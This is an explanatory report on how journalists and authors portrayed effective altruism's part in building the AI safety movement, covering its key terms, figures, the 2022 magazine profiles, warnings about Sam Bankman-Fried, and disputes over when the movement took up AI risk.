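# Magazine and Book Accounts of Effective Altruism's Part in Building the AI Safety Movement

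## Effective altruism, AI safety and the reporting that links them

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. It began in Oxford around 2009, and its best-known cause was providing malaria nets, which are cheap and save children's lives in Africa. By 2022 its richest donors were also funding work on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy humanity, and people from the movement held jobs at the leading AI companies. Magazine, newspaper and book writers have since tried to explain how a charity movement came to play such a large part in AI. They give conflicting explanations, some about ideas and others about money or recruiting, and disagree even on whether AI came late to the movement or was there from the start.

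### The terms

Seventeen people involved in a new Oxford charity chose the name "effective altruism" on 3 December 2011, according to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019). William MacAskill, one of the seventeen, defines it as two projects: working out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then acting on the answer. "Good" here means, as a first approximation, people's wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition does not require sacrifice or name a cause, so work on malaria and work on AI both have to be justified. Adherents usually score a problem on its size, how far extra effort would help, and how few others are working on it.

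The underlying idea is expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Karen Hao gives an example in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, taken from a 2013 paper in which MacAskill defended "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. Suppose a rich graduate can pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined. Suppose also that half of the good the graduate would have done there would have happened anyway. Donating then does 2 × 10 ÷ ½ = 40 times as much good as working for that charity. Hao calls the inputs arbitrary, which is fair, since halving either of the first two halves the answer. The same multiplication explains how AI gets onto effective altruism's list of causes. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing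 eight billion people comes to 800,000 expected deaths, more than malaria causes in a year.

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Reporters define it differently. *Want to Do More Good?* (Bajekal, 2022), a Time cover story, kept close to that wording. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) defined longtermism as the belief that unlikely but existential threats are humanity's most pressing problems, which replaces the moral view with a conclusion about where the danger lies. Nitasha Tiku went further in a Washington Post feature, which also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). She described longtermism as putting people who may live millions of years from now ahead of present-day suffering. Some longtermists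 do hold that view, but MacAskill, who wrote the best-known book on the subject, told Bajekal for the 2022 Time story that he had donated that year to a charity working to end childhood lead exposure.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A dictatorship that used AI to make its ideology permanent would therefore qualify even if nobody died. Climate change threatens millions of lives, but MacAskill treats it as existential only in the extreme case where agriculture fails.

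AI safety is research and policy work meant to stop advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Much of it concerns "alignment", which means getting AI systems to act on human values. A common example of the danger is a system that pursues a trivial goal, such as making paper clips, and kills everyone in the process. Researchers in AI ethics instead study harms that already exist, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. One of them, Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Tiku that the safety camp had "hijacked" the conversation.

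The rationalists are the community around the website LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They first came together over an interest in clear reasoning, and many came to worry about AI through Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. MIT Technology Review counts the institute's early research among the sources of effective altruism.

These groups share many people, and individual cases show the differences best. Naina Bajekal, who wrote the Time cover story, practices effective altruism without AI safety. She signed the movement's giving pledge in 2014 and gives about 15% of her pre-tax income, mostly to charities for health, climate and animals. Schneier on Security, a blog on technology and security, counts Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, among the AI safety people, and links effective altruism only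 to some of the wealthy backers who amplify their warnings. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow, helped create a course on preventing human extinction but regards climate change as a bigger threat than rogue AI. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, is a longtermist by some definitions and a sharp critic of the movement's leadership. By contrast, Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute personally endorsed the effective altruists' definition of themselves. Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student in Tiku's feature, cared about animal welfare, joined the campus effective altruism club, and then founded an AI safety group.

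*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, a 2023 Crooked Timber piece by academics, traces the founding texts of AI safety back to longtermism and effective altruism. This is good evidence about the texts, but it does not settle what any particular researcher believes today.

### People and organisations

MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at Oxford, appears in nearly every account. In 2009 he and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher also at Oxford, launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Two years later MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good and is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism began as an umbrella organisation for both. Ord also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre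 that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study threats to humanity and that closed in 2024. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the case for AI danger to many readers.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked at a hedge fund, co-founded GiveWell in 2007 to rank charities by how much good they do per dollar. He later led Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has long been the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, the former journalist Cari Tuna. The movement's other major donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he would give away almost all of his fortune. His FTX Future Fund made grants from early 2022 until the exchange collapsed that November. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud, as Beck (2026) notes in a review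 of a book on the affair.

Two AI companies also figure in these accounts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. People who left OpenAI, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky.

### The features and books

The early accounts were friendly, or at least curious. One reader on the movement's online forum saw Gideon Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker profile of MacAskill, *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism*, as a portrait of the movement as much as of the man. Bajekal's cover story came out the same week, and Dylan Matthews of Vox wrote that month about the movement's new billions. After FTX fell, coverage turned to the movement's dealings with its donor, in Tiku's *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* (2022) and Semafor's *Effective Altruism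 group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022). TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* took the inquiry further in March 2023. A separate TIME investigation that February and a Bloomberg feature in March reported women's accounts of harassment and abuse. A forum post, *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, quotes the Bloomberg feature at length.

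From mid-2023, AI itself became the main subject of the reporting. Roose (2023) reported from inside Anthropic in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, and Brendan Bordelon of Politico investigated the movement's money in Washington. Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* and David Morris's *Stealing the Future* returned to Bankman-Fried, as did Wenar (2024) in a hostile essay for Wired. By the time Nolan and Forlini (2026) published *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, the movement had become a target for the American government.

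| Date | Author and outlet | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Gideon Lewis-Kraus, New Yorker | MacAskill's life as a way into the movement |
| August 2022 | Bajekal, Time | Sympathetic cover story on a growing movement |
| August 2022 | Dylan Matthews, Vox | How a niche group came into billions |
| October 2022 | MIT Technology Review | Longtermism as rule by a few technocrats |
| November 2022 | Tiku, Washington Post | The movement as Bankman-Fried's shield |
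| November 2022 | Semafor | What trustees discussed in 2018 |
| February 2023 | TIME | Women's allegations of misconduct |
| March 2023 | Bloomberg | Abuse in rationalist circles |
| March 2023 | TIME | Early warnings about Bankman-Fried |
| July 2023 | Tiku, Washington Post, also in Anchorage Daily News | Donors' recruiting of students for AI safety |
| July 2023 | Roose, New York Times | Anxiety inside Anthropic |
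| October 2023 | Michael Lewis, *Going Infinite* | Bankman-Fried from close up |
| October 2023 | Brendan Bordelon, Politico | Movement-funded AI advisers in Washington |
| March 2024 | Wenar, Wired | The movement as morally bankrupt |
| 2025 | Karen Hao, *Empire of AI* | OpenAI's history, with a chapter on the movement |
| 2025 | David Morris, *Stealing the Future* | The FTX fraud and the ideas around it |
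| September 2026 | Nolan and Forlini, Fortune | The movement's name as a political weapon |

The writers varied widely in how close they were to their subjects. Bajekal disclosed her pledge and added that she had never attended a movement event before she began reporting. Semafor disclosed that Bankman-Fried was one of its investors. Kevin Roose spent several weeks at Anthropic. Lewis was writing about Bankman-Fried before the story had ended, and Bullough was already looking forward to the book in November 2022, in *The fall of crypto takes down ‘effective altruism’*. These circumstances give readers some idea of which passages to check first, but they don't make an account wrong.

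### Four kinds of claim

A feature can be right about an event and wrong about its cause, so rating it accurate or inaccurate as a whole makes little sense. The works in the table make four kinds of claims: what happened, how large a sum was, what caused an event, and what will happen.

Readers can check accounts of an event against documents and independent witnesses. Accounts differ, for example, on when MacAskill met Bankman-Fried for the lunch at which he urged him to earn to give. Bajekal put the meeting in 2012, but an investigation that her own magazine, TIME, published seven months later put it in 2013. Tiku wrote that Bankman-Fried was then a junior at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which fits either date because his junior year ran from autumn 2012 to spring 2013. This discrepancy matters less than claims about private conversations, for which readers depend on what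 the reporter says about sourcing. For its claim that at least three people cautioned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried, TIME cited interviews with four people and emails that its reporter had seen.

Published figures for effective altruism's funding may differ widely and still be correct, because some count pledges and others count grants paid. MIT Technology Review repeated an estimate by 80,000 Hours that donors had "committed" $46 billion to the movement's causes between 2015 and 2021. That figure was mostly fortunes that rich people had said they would give away some day, and Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers*, a hostile essay written after FTX failed, pointed out that much of it was Bankman-Fried's. Bajekal found that foundations aligned with the movement paid out a little over $600 million in publicly listed grants in 2021.

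The accounts make many causal claims, which are the hardest kind to test. Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that interest in catastrophic AI risk was growing in 2021 "chiefly due to" effective altruism's spreading influence, which she attributes to billionaires' money. By her figures, the movement's funding for AI safety passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. But in the same passage she mentions the leap in ability between two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and says that the money and the alarm fed each other. Because funding jumped just after the technology did, the timing can't show which did more to raise interest. FTX's money vanished in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, and by Tiku's account discussion of AI safety then exploded. So progress in AI could drive interest even while one of the movement's main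 funders was in bankruptcy. Hao's evidence is too weak to show that effective altruism was the chief cause of the growing interest in 2021, although it seems safe to call it a partial cause.

A forecast can only be scored if it has a date and a recognisable outcome. When Tiku asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, Edwards answered "Not happening", because too many humans were in the loop and would be "for 20 or 30 years". His answer includes a date, which most forecasts in these works lack, but "in the loop" is ambiguous. Two fair judges in 2043 could score the answer differently, depending on whether they count someone who signs off a machine's decisions without reading them.

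### Who counts as an effective altruist

Nearly all the accounts also describe particular people or companies as effective altruist, a claim that is easy to miss and that no membership list exists to check. The closest thing is the Giving What We Can pledge, which more than 7,000 people had signed by August 2022, but MIT Technology Review noted that signatories need not show that they have given anything to appear publicly as signatories. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, defines participation more broadly, to include anyone who applies its principles to find better ways of helping others. That must include people who have never heard the term and some who dislike it.

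The movement's 2024 survey was open to anyone who felt even loosely involved and drew 2,078 responses. Because the movement's true make-up is unknown, nobody can say how typical the respondents were. Nolan and Forlini nonetheless used the survey to describe the movement's "members" as 70% left-leaning. The choice of whom to count also changes what the movement seems to care about. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that highly engaged respondents rated AI risk higher than others did, while the less engaged put more weight on poverty, global health and climate change. A reporter who spends a month among staff and conference-goers will therefore find a movement focused on AI, though a random sample of donors might well talk more about malaria.

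Writers disagree about whether Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist. Raw Story's *Sam Bankman-Fried is not an effective altruist* says he was not, while Wenar called him the movement's "perfect prophet". He was formally affiliated with the movement, having sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism's American arm until 2019, as Semafor reported. After the collapse, MacAskill addressed Bankman-Fried's conduct rather than this affiliation, saying that the movement had always stressed honesty and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had not listened.

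Hao writes that many people in technology dropped the effective altruist label after FTX fell but kept the friendships and the vocabulary. A denial of affiliation from 2023 or later is therefore weaker evidence than a declaration from 2021. Since September 2026 there has also been pressure to apply the label to others. The American Department of War has posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and officials who want to discredit worries about AI have a reason to call anyone who voices them an effective altruist.

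Companies are harder still to label, because a company cannot sign a pledge. Writers infer a company's allegiance from its founders, investors, staff or family ties, which can conflict. Karnofsky's marriage to one of Anthropic's founders shows that the two circles know each other well, but not how Anthropic decides when to release a model. The most useful evidence leaves a dated record: a person's own description of themselves at the time, a signed pledge, a job or board seat at one of the movement's organisations, or a grant. A writer who uses the label should be able to say which of these supports it.

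## The magazine profiles of 2022

Three long articles about effective altruism came out within days of each other in August 2022: Gideon Lewis-Kraus's profile of MacAskill in the New Yorker, Dylan Matthews's essay in Vox and Naina Bajekal's cover story in Time. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* went on sale in the United States on 16 August. Articles by Émile Torres in Salon in September and Rebecca Ackermann in MIT Technology Review in October were more hostile. FTX collapsed in November, so all five articles reflect what reporters could see while Bankman-Fried was still funding the movement.

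### The New Yorker profile

Lewis-Kraus's article runs to about 10,000 words and draws on several days with MacAskill, according to *Will MacAskill media for WWOTF full list*, a reader's catalogue of the book's publicity. It begins with MacAskill's life and moves on to the movement's history and current disputes. Lewis-Kraus swam in a frigid lake with MacAskill and spent a week in Oxford a month into the war in Ukraine, so around late March. Ord, Karnofsky and Julia Wise, the community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism, appear in the article, as do several dissenters, some unnamed.

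One worry was that the movement had begun to spend heavily on its own growth. The reasoning was that a few thousand dollars of recruiting would pay for itself many times over if it might produce another Bankman-Fried. Similarly, if an effective altruist's working hour was valuable enough, it made sense to pay someone else to do the laundry, and some undergraduate groups had laundry services. Lewis-Kraus saw a resemblance to multilevel marketing, in which sellers profit by signing up more sellers. He quoted Josh Morrison, a kidney donor who founded a pandemic-response organisation, on the "Ponzi-ishness of the whole thing".

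Other reporters noticed the same change. Matthews, who spoke at the movement's 2015 conference, wrote in Vox that the organisers were short of cash when he asked about travel costs. By 2021, Bankman-Fried's foundation was offering 10 to 25 people a trip to the Bahamas, up to six months' housing and $10,000 each. Bajekal had a vegan lunch in an Oxford building with a gym and a nap room, where MacAskill sometimes missed the early days of bread and hummus in a basement. These anecdotes don't show how large the spending was, but Bajekal's figures give an upper limit for one funder. Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants, including those for community growth, made up 28% of its total in 2021.

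Lewis-Kraus also thought that funders could easily capture the movement's priorities. Carla Zoe Cremer, a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, told him that everyone was now in the Bahamas and had to sit through three-hour podcasts with Bankman-Fried "because he's the one with all the money". Cremer said people assumed that someone good at crypto must be good at public policy.

The dissenters went further and said that the movement's leaders would say anything in public to maximise their impact. Lewis-Kraus thought some of this was overstated, such as the rumours of secret documents and councils. But he described a core group that controlled public messaging and had debated how to say that climate change probably mattered less than runaway AI "without sounding like denialists or jerks". He even wondered whether the swim in the lake was calculated to seem spontaneous.

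His sharpest line was that it seemed "convenient" for a group of moral philosophers and computer scientists to conclude that moral philosophers and computer scientists were the people to safeguard humanity's future. Ackermann made much the same point two months later. The point gives a reason to suspect bias, but it is weaker than it sounds, because people can have an interest in a belief that is true, and the people who understand a technology best usually work on it. Not all computer scientists reached that conclusion, either. Timnit Gebru, who is one, told Ackermann that it was "very strange" to decide that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence.

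Lewis-Kraus left open the question in his profile's subtitle, which was whether MacAskill's followers had seen the world's threats clearly or lost their way. He wrote that the movement could look like "a chipper doomsday cult" from outside, but that its members felt they were only working out how to share out scarce money and effort. He thought charities and governments mostly do this with "perhaps one thought too few". The phrase reverses the philosopher Bernard Williams's objection that a man who stops to calculate before saving his own wife has had one thought too many.

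### How insiders judged it

Most effective altruists who commented on the profile liked it. One forum reader said it was neither hagiography nor a hit piece. Devin Kalish raised the most detailed objections in *Cover story on EA in Time magazine*, a thread that TW123 (2022) opened the day Bajekal's story appeared. Kalish ranked the New Yorker piece as the most flawed of the three August articles but also the most ambitious, and excused many of the flaws because its author had known the least about the movement beforehand.

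Kalish defended the Bankman-Fried podcast by pointing out that the programme belonged to 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, that Bankman-Fried was by far the most successful example of earning to give, and that three hours was a normal length for an episode. This addresses the detail about length, but it does not address Cremer's complaint that a donor's wealth got him a hearing on policy.

Two of Kalish's other objections are stronger. The first concerned Lewis-Kraus's suggestion that fear of AI was a product of its time, like fear of overpopulation in the era of the film *Soylent Green*, with *The Matrix* as AI's equivalent. Kalish pointed out that AI is one of the oldest themes in science fiction, that *The Matrix* was more than 20 years old, and that *Dr. Strangelove* would have been a less flattering comparison for the sceptic, since the danger of nuclear war was real. The second concerned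 spending on recruitment. Many of the movement's favoured causes were short of people more than money, and Kalish thought the controversy largely depended on this fact, which the profile did not discuss. Matthews gave the example of Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who left Google to work on detecting pandemics, partly because money had become less scarce. Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, had given away $400,000 in 2021.

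Lewis-Kraus also wrote that he could see the comfort of taking refuge in distant catastrophes while a war was going on. Kalish answered that worry about AI had given some people serious mental health problems and driven some out of the movement. Kalish also mentioned having had such problems to some degree.

A second forum reviewer thought the profile was essentially correct and its author "as good as magazine writers get", but listed several errors. The profile had urged effective altruists beyond the outlook of the "benevolent capitalist" by remarking that Friedrich Engels worked in a mill to support Karl Marx. The reviewer noted that Engels was a part-owner of the mill, and so a benevolent capitalist himself. The reviewer also listed as an error the statement that the chances of human extinction in the next century were "about 1–6, or the odds of Russian roulette". Read strictly, odds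 of one to six mean one chance in seven, while Russian roulette with one bullet and six chambers is one chance in six.

The reviewer missed a more important mistake in that sentence. The number matches Ord's estimate in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, but Ord was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction. His figure for extinction alone would have to be lower. The reviewer also found AI risk "oddly underemphasised", although the subtitle described the article's subjects as people who "fret about runaway A.I."

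### Time, Vox, MIT Technology Review and Salon

Bajekal was mainly interested in how a person should live, including how much comfort to give up and how to do good without going mad. She interviewed MacAskill, Ord, Wise, Todd, Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours and Alexander Berger, a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, all of whom worked inside the movement. The only critic she named was the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, whom she quoted from a seven-year-old book review. AI appears in her article in lists of dangers, beside engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, but she never explains how it might hurt anyone. A reader could finish the article without learning that AI had become one of the movement's largest concerns.

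Matthews put AI near the centre of his essay. He had signed the giving pledge and co-founded Future Perfect, the Vox section that published the essay, and he disclosed that the section had received a grant from Bankman-Fried's philanthropic arm. He spoke to Ord and to the pollster David Shor, and took much of the rest of his material from forum posts and podcasts. He wrote that in 2015 he had thought the idea of a superintelligent machine ridiculous. The speed of progress had changed his mind about the danger but not about the remedies, and he was still giving to bed nets. His remaining worry was what philanthropists call "sign uncertainty", where nobody can tell whether a grant will make matters better or worse. His example was Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, which might have helped safety research or just sped up the technology.

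Matthews's essay is the most informative of the group on AI, but it too contains a slip. He cites a poll "this year" in which AI researchers gave even odds of machines surpassing humans at every task by 2059. He then says that the poll preceded some of the biggest advances of the past five years, and calculates his age in 2061. These sentences make sense only if he or an editor updated the result of an older survey without changing the surrounding text. The essay mentions outside critics of longtermism only as a group, without naming or quoting any of them.

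Ackermann reversed that selection. Her article in MIT Technology Review quotes Gebru, Luke Kemp, the philanthropy journalist David Callahan and two people from progressive foundations, Farhad Ebrahimi and Vanessa Daniel. Julia Wise speaks for the movement, and MacAskill appears only through his book and old interviews. Ackermann presents AI catastrophe as one of several "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction". She includes no reply from an AI safety researcher and doesn't explain why anyone might expect trouble from advanced AI. She also calls MacAskill "a Cambridge philosopher", though he studied there and worked at Oxford. Her criticisms of the movement's charity work are better supported. For instance, she reports that GiveWell had sent more than $12 million that year to deworming programmes despite a serious dispute over the research behind them.

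Salon published Torres (2022), *Selling "longtermism"*, as commentary. Torres built the case almost entirely from the movement's own posts and papers, plus one quotation from an interview with the philosopher Simon Knutsson. The article hardly mentions the danger from AI. It focuses on what longtermists hoped for, including vast numbers of digital people living in simulations, and on why the public heard so little about it. MacAskill had co-written a 2021 paper that put the possible number of such people in the Milky Way at around 10^45, yet his book barely mentions the idea. Asked about this on Reddit, he said that he had run out of space. Torres guessed that the real reason was fear of sounding too strange. That may be right, but MacAskill had already put his name to the number in a paper anyone could read, which makes it less likely that he was trying to hide the idea.

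Torres also suggested that Ord had chosen one in six for its effect on donors, since a much smaller number would attract no money and a much larger one would cause despair. Torres gives no evidence for this in the article beyond the number's convenience. The comparison with the futurist Bruce Tonn, who put the chance of extinction at one in tens of millions or less, doesn't work either, because Ord wasn't estimating extinction.

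Of these four articles, only Matthews's mentioned that MacAskill was on the staff of the FTX Future Fund. Alice Crary's spring 2023 essay, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, later described him as an adviser to it. In either role, he was helping to distribute a billionaire's money while reporters were asking him about the risks of relying on billionaires. Bajekal quoted him saying that he got no financial benefit from his work, and explained that he lived on £26,000 a year and gave away the rest. That is relevant to his motives, but her readers also needed to know about his position at the fund.

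### The campaign for *What We Owe the Future*

The book's publicity campaign explains why so much coverage appeared at once. MacAskill's team began in April by promoting the book to members of the movement. *What We Owe The Future EA April pre-order campaign* offered people who ordered early a chance to discuss the book with MacAskill over Zoom. In *Announcing What We Owe The Future*, he told forum readers that pre-ordering was probably the most useful thing they could do for the launch. The team planned a wider campaign for mid-June.

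The team's post *What are great marketing ideas to encourage pre-orders of What We Owe The Future?* explains that early orders persuade booksellers to stock more copies and display them better. They also count towards first-week sales, which decide whether a book reaches the bestseller lists. "Organic" orders, meaning 20 copies or fewer from an individual's account, mattered most, so the team put off large giveaways until after the launch. MacAskill used different shop links in different media because sales spread over several booksellers help with the lists. The team especially wanted to reach young people who might change careers, so the campaign was partly a recruiting drive.

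*Will MacAskill media for WWOTF full list* counts 16 podcasts, 18 articles and six other items, mostly videos, from the publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill wrote five of the articles, if an extract from the book counts. The blogger Scott Alexander joked that if the purpose of a book is publicity, MacAskill was "the greatest English writer since Shakespeare". Crary called the summer of 2022 longtermism's "coming out party" and the coverage largely positive, which is fair, although she mistook Bajekal's feature for a review of the book.

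The campaign's cost is uncertain. In a later article, Torres reported that one public relations firm received $12,000 a month and that MacAskill's team had "floated" a ceiling of $10 million, on the word of a single unnamed person. Sceptical forum readers calculated that $10 million would pay for nearly 140 such firms for six months. A ceiling mentioned in a meeting is not evidence of what the team spent, so the $10 million figure should not be cited as the campaign's budget.

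The launch date can explain an article's timing without explaining its content, and Lewis-Kraus plainly did not write to suit the campaign. Bajekal's article in Time, however, did use the campaign's wording. The pre-order page defined longtermism as the view that positively impacting the long-term future "is a key moral priority of our time", and Bajekal used the same phrase in defining it as the view that positively influencing that future is such a priority.

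Torres had traced that mild wording to a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill considered whether to define longtermism as the view that people should be particularly concerned about long-run outcomes, or most concerned about them. He thought the stronger view was probably right, but came to favour the weaker definition because many people, including policymakers, would find it attractive, and because most of what longtermists wanted would follow if the public accepted it. The post is the best evidence for the New Yorker's claim that leaders managed their message. It was public, so the charge of deceit goes too far, but it shows that MacAskill chose a definition partly for its appeal when many readers would have taken it as neutral. Matthews, the most sympathetic of the writers, gave the strong version, that ensuring humanity has a future is the most important thing an altruist can do now.

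### Cremer and Kemp

Three of the five articles rely on the same two critics, Cremer and Kemp, who wrote a 2021 paper, "Democratising Risk", on how researchers study threats to humanity. They objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which treats the fullest possible development of technology as plainly good and leaves out more common moral views. Cremer later wrote, in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), that by then she and Kemp thought much of the field's methodology "made no sense", and that effective altruists funded, populated and drove the field.

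The response to the paper became better known than its contents. In a forum post that Torres quoted at length, Cremer said that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. She said some senior scholars had tried to stop publication, telling them privately that criticism of the movement's central figures would cut off funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. In her experience, how strongly a reviewer identified with effective altruism best predicted a hostile review. Kemp told Ackermann that a few funders with a particular ideology select the ideas they like, knowingly or not, and that researchers learn to use the funders' language.

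Cremer then took proposals for reform to MacAskill. A written list separated those the movement should hire someone full-time to implement from those that needed more study first. Lewis-Kraus reported that Cremer felt MacAskill had "listened perfunctorily and done nothing". On Twitter, Cremer compared talking to MacAskill with talking to "the PR shopfront".

The New Yorker, Salon and MIT Technology Review all told one side of the same dispute, though readers could easily have taken it for three separate discoveries. Cremer and Kemp are first-hand witnesses to how colleagues treated them, and they went on the record at some professional risk. These accounts don't name the scholars who allegedly tried to block the paper, so those scholars had no chance to reply. There is also some evidence on the other side, since the Centre for Effective Altruism held a contest for criticism of the movement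 in June 2022, and the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical views on AI. But prizes from a funder don't answer Kemp's complaint about funders. After the collapse, Cremer's list gained new readers, and the forum post *If EA community building could be net negative what follows* called for the movement to adopt it.

### Warnings about Bankman-Fried before November 2022

The movement's dependence on rich donors was public knowledge in the summer of 2022. Axios' *Effective altruism* (2022) reported on 13 August that the movement had become an arm of "Big Philanthropy", with billionaire megadonors. Bajekal wrote that most of the new wealth came from two men, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. She gave the danger of relying on them half a sentence, saying that MacAskill counted on billionaires and worried about depending on them. He then told her that people have misused the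 ideas of every moral movement to justify bad actions, and cited Stalin's use of Marx as one example.

Matthews gave the plainest financial warning, in Vox, noting that the movement's funding could swing with the fortunes of a handful of people. Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth had fallen from $25.9 billion on 29 March to $8.1 billion on 30 June before recovering to $12.8 billion. Matthews put the movement's total resources at $26.6 billion, so nearly half depended on Bankman-Fried's crypto holdings. A month later, Torres was still using the 2021 estimate of $46 billion. Matthews's first warning covered only the risk of a falling market, but near the end of the essay he feared that it "could all come crashing down" and mentioned donors' actions as well as their fortunes.

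Cremer's remark in the New Yorker was the most pointed about Bankman-Fried himself, but it concerned unearned authority. Members of the movement had been debating a related problem for months. The fundraiser George Rosenfeld warned that free spending might damage the movement's reputation and judgement, in the second most popular post in the history of its forum. MacAskill's reply was the most popular. In Oregon, where Bankman-Fried had backed a congressional candidate, a weekly newspaper suspected him of buying influence for the crypto industry.

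None of the articles in Time, Vox, Salon or MIT Technology Review raised the possibility that the money was stolen. Ackermann came closest in October, when she asked why the wealthy should decide where charity goes, especially if they were extracting their wealth from workers or the public, "as may be the case with some crypto executives". She made the remark in passing and did not name Bankman-Fried, whom she went on to describe as immensely wealthy. Profile writers could not fairly be expected to detect a fraud inside a private company, but they had good reason to ask what would happen to the organisations Bankman-Fried funded if he failed. Only Matthews came close to asking this.

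Matthews returned to the subject in December, after FTX collapsed. Chappell's (2022) *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"* quotes him blaming the movement's culture, which he called "deeply immature and myopic", rather than earning to give, billionaires' money or longtermism as such. Four months earlier, he had said he most wanted to protect the movement's spirit of inquiry, which he called "rigorous and respectful and gracious".

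## When effective altruists took up AI risk

Most features about effective altruism describe a shift from malaria nets to AI. The 2022 profiles largely did, and Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, from December 2023, gives one of the fullest accounts. It describes an early movement that sent money to poor countries because saving a life there costs about 180 times less than in the United States or Britain. It says newer fixations, chiefly AI, then displaced those causes. Crary likewise writes that longtermism arrived while the movement's spending was growing to more than $400 million a year.

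The late-turn story holds that the founders put global poverty first until around the mid-2010s and then moved to AI. The early-commitment story holds that they already cared most about existential risk when they set up their organisations, but emphasised poverty work in public. Its main proponent is Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), Gleiberman argues that the AI agenda was "hidden in plain sight" from the beginning.

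A founder's mention of extinction in 2010 is weak evidence of early commitment, since people can take an interest in several problems at once. It would be stronger evidence if a founder had ranked existential risk above poverty in writing before about 2012, or had told colleagues to keep quiet about it. A dated change of mind by someone who controlled a lot of money would support the view that the movement turned to the cause late, as would budgets that shifted years after the founding. Existential risk also includes asteroids and pandemics, so an early document about it isn't necessarily about AI.

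### Before the movement had a name

The case for giving money to prevent extinction is older than effective altruism. Nick Bostrom made it in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which Gleiberman examines in a companion paper, *Doing Transhumanism Better*. Bostrom argued that utilitarian donors should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. If humanity will one day settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay loses more than 10^29 potential lives, but that is a tiny fraction of what would be lost in a catastrophe that prevented settlement. Quillette quotes a far lower figure from the same paper, 100 trillion lives a second, which assumes that all the people are biological.

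Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, used the language of cost-effective charity even earlier, asking donors in 2002 whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else.

Jason Matheny, a researcher who worked on both public health and extinction, connected the two subjects. According to Gleiberman, in 2006 Matheny was already presenting the reduction of existential risk as the most cost-effective way to save lives through donations, and he was still promoting the cause in 2009. His best-known paper on existential risk, from 2007, used asteroids as its worked example. Ord credits Matheny with introducing him to the health measures used to compare charities, the method behind the case for malaria nets.

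Ord later wrote that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk the day they met in 2003. Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2007 when he thought of Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped make its first logo. Also in 2007, Carl Shulman, who became one of the movement's most influential thinkers, posted an agenda on Felicifia, a utilitarian forum. Gleiberman calls Shulman's agenda virtually identical to today's longtermist agenda.

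Nick Beckstead is the clearest case of an effective altruist whose public message differed from his research. He co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can at Rutgers University in 2010, and in press and television appearances that year and the next he talked about global poverty. By 2011 he was also writing a doctoral thesis on existential risk, an extract from which won a competition at Bostrom's institute. In 2012 he was one of four people who launched the Centre for Effective Altruism, and in 2013 he finished the thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*.

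These facts rule out the simplest account of a late turn to AI, in which Silicon Valley donors brought existential risk into the movement from outside. They don't show that all the founders ranked existential risk first. As worded in 2011, the pledge that Ord and MacAskill launched committed its members to give to whatever would best fight poverty in developing countries. That would have been an odd choice for people whose main aim was to fund AI research.

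### What MacAskill wrote in 2012

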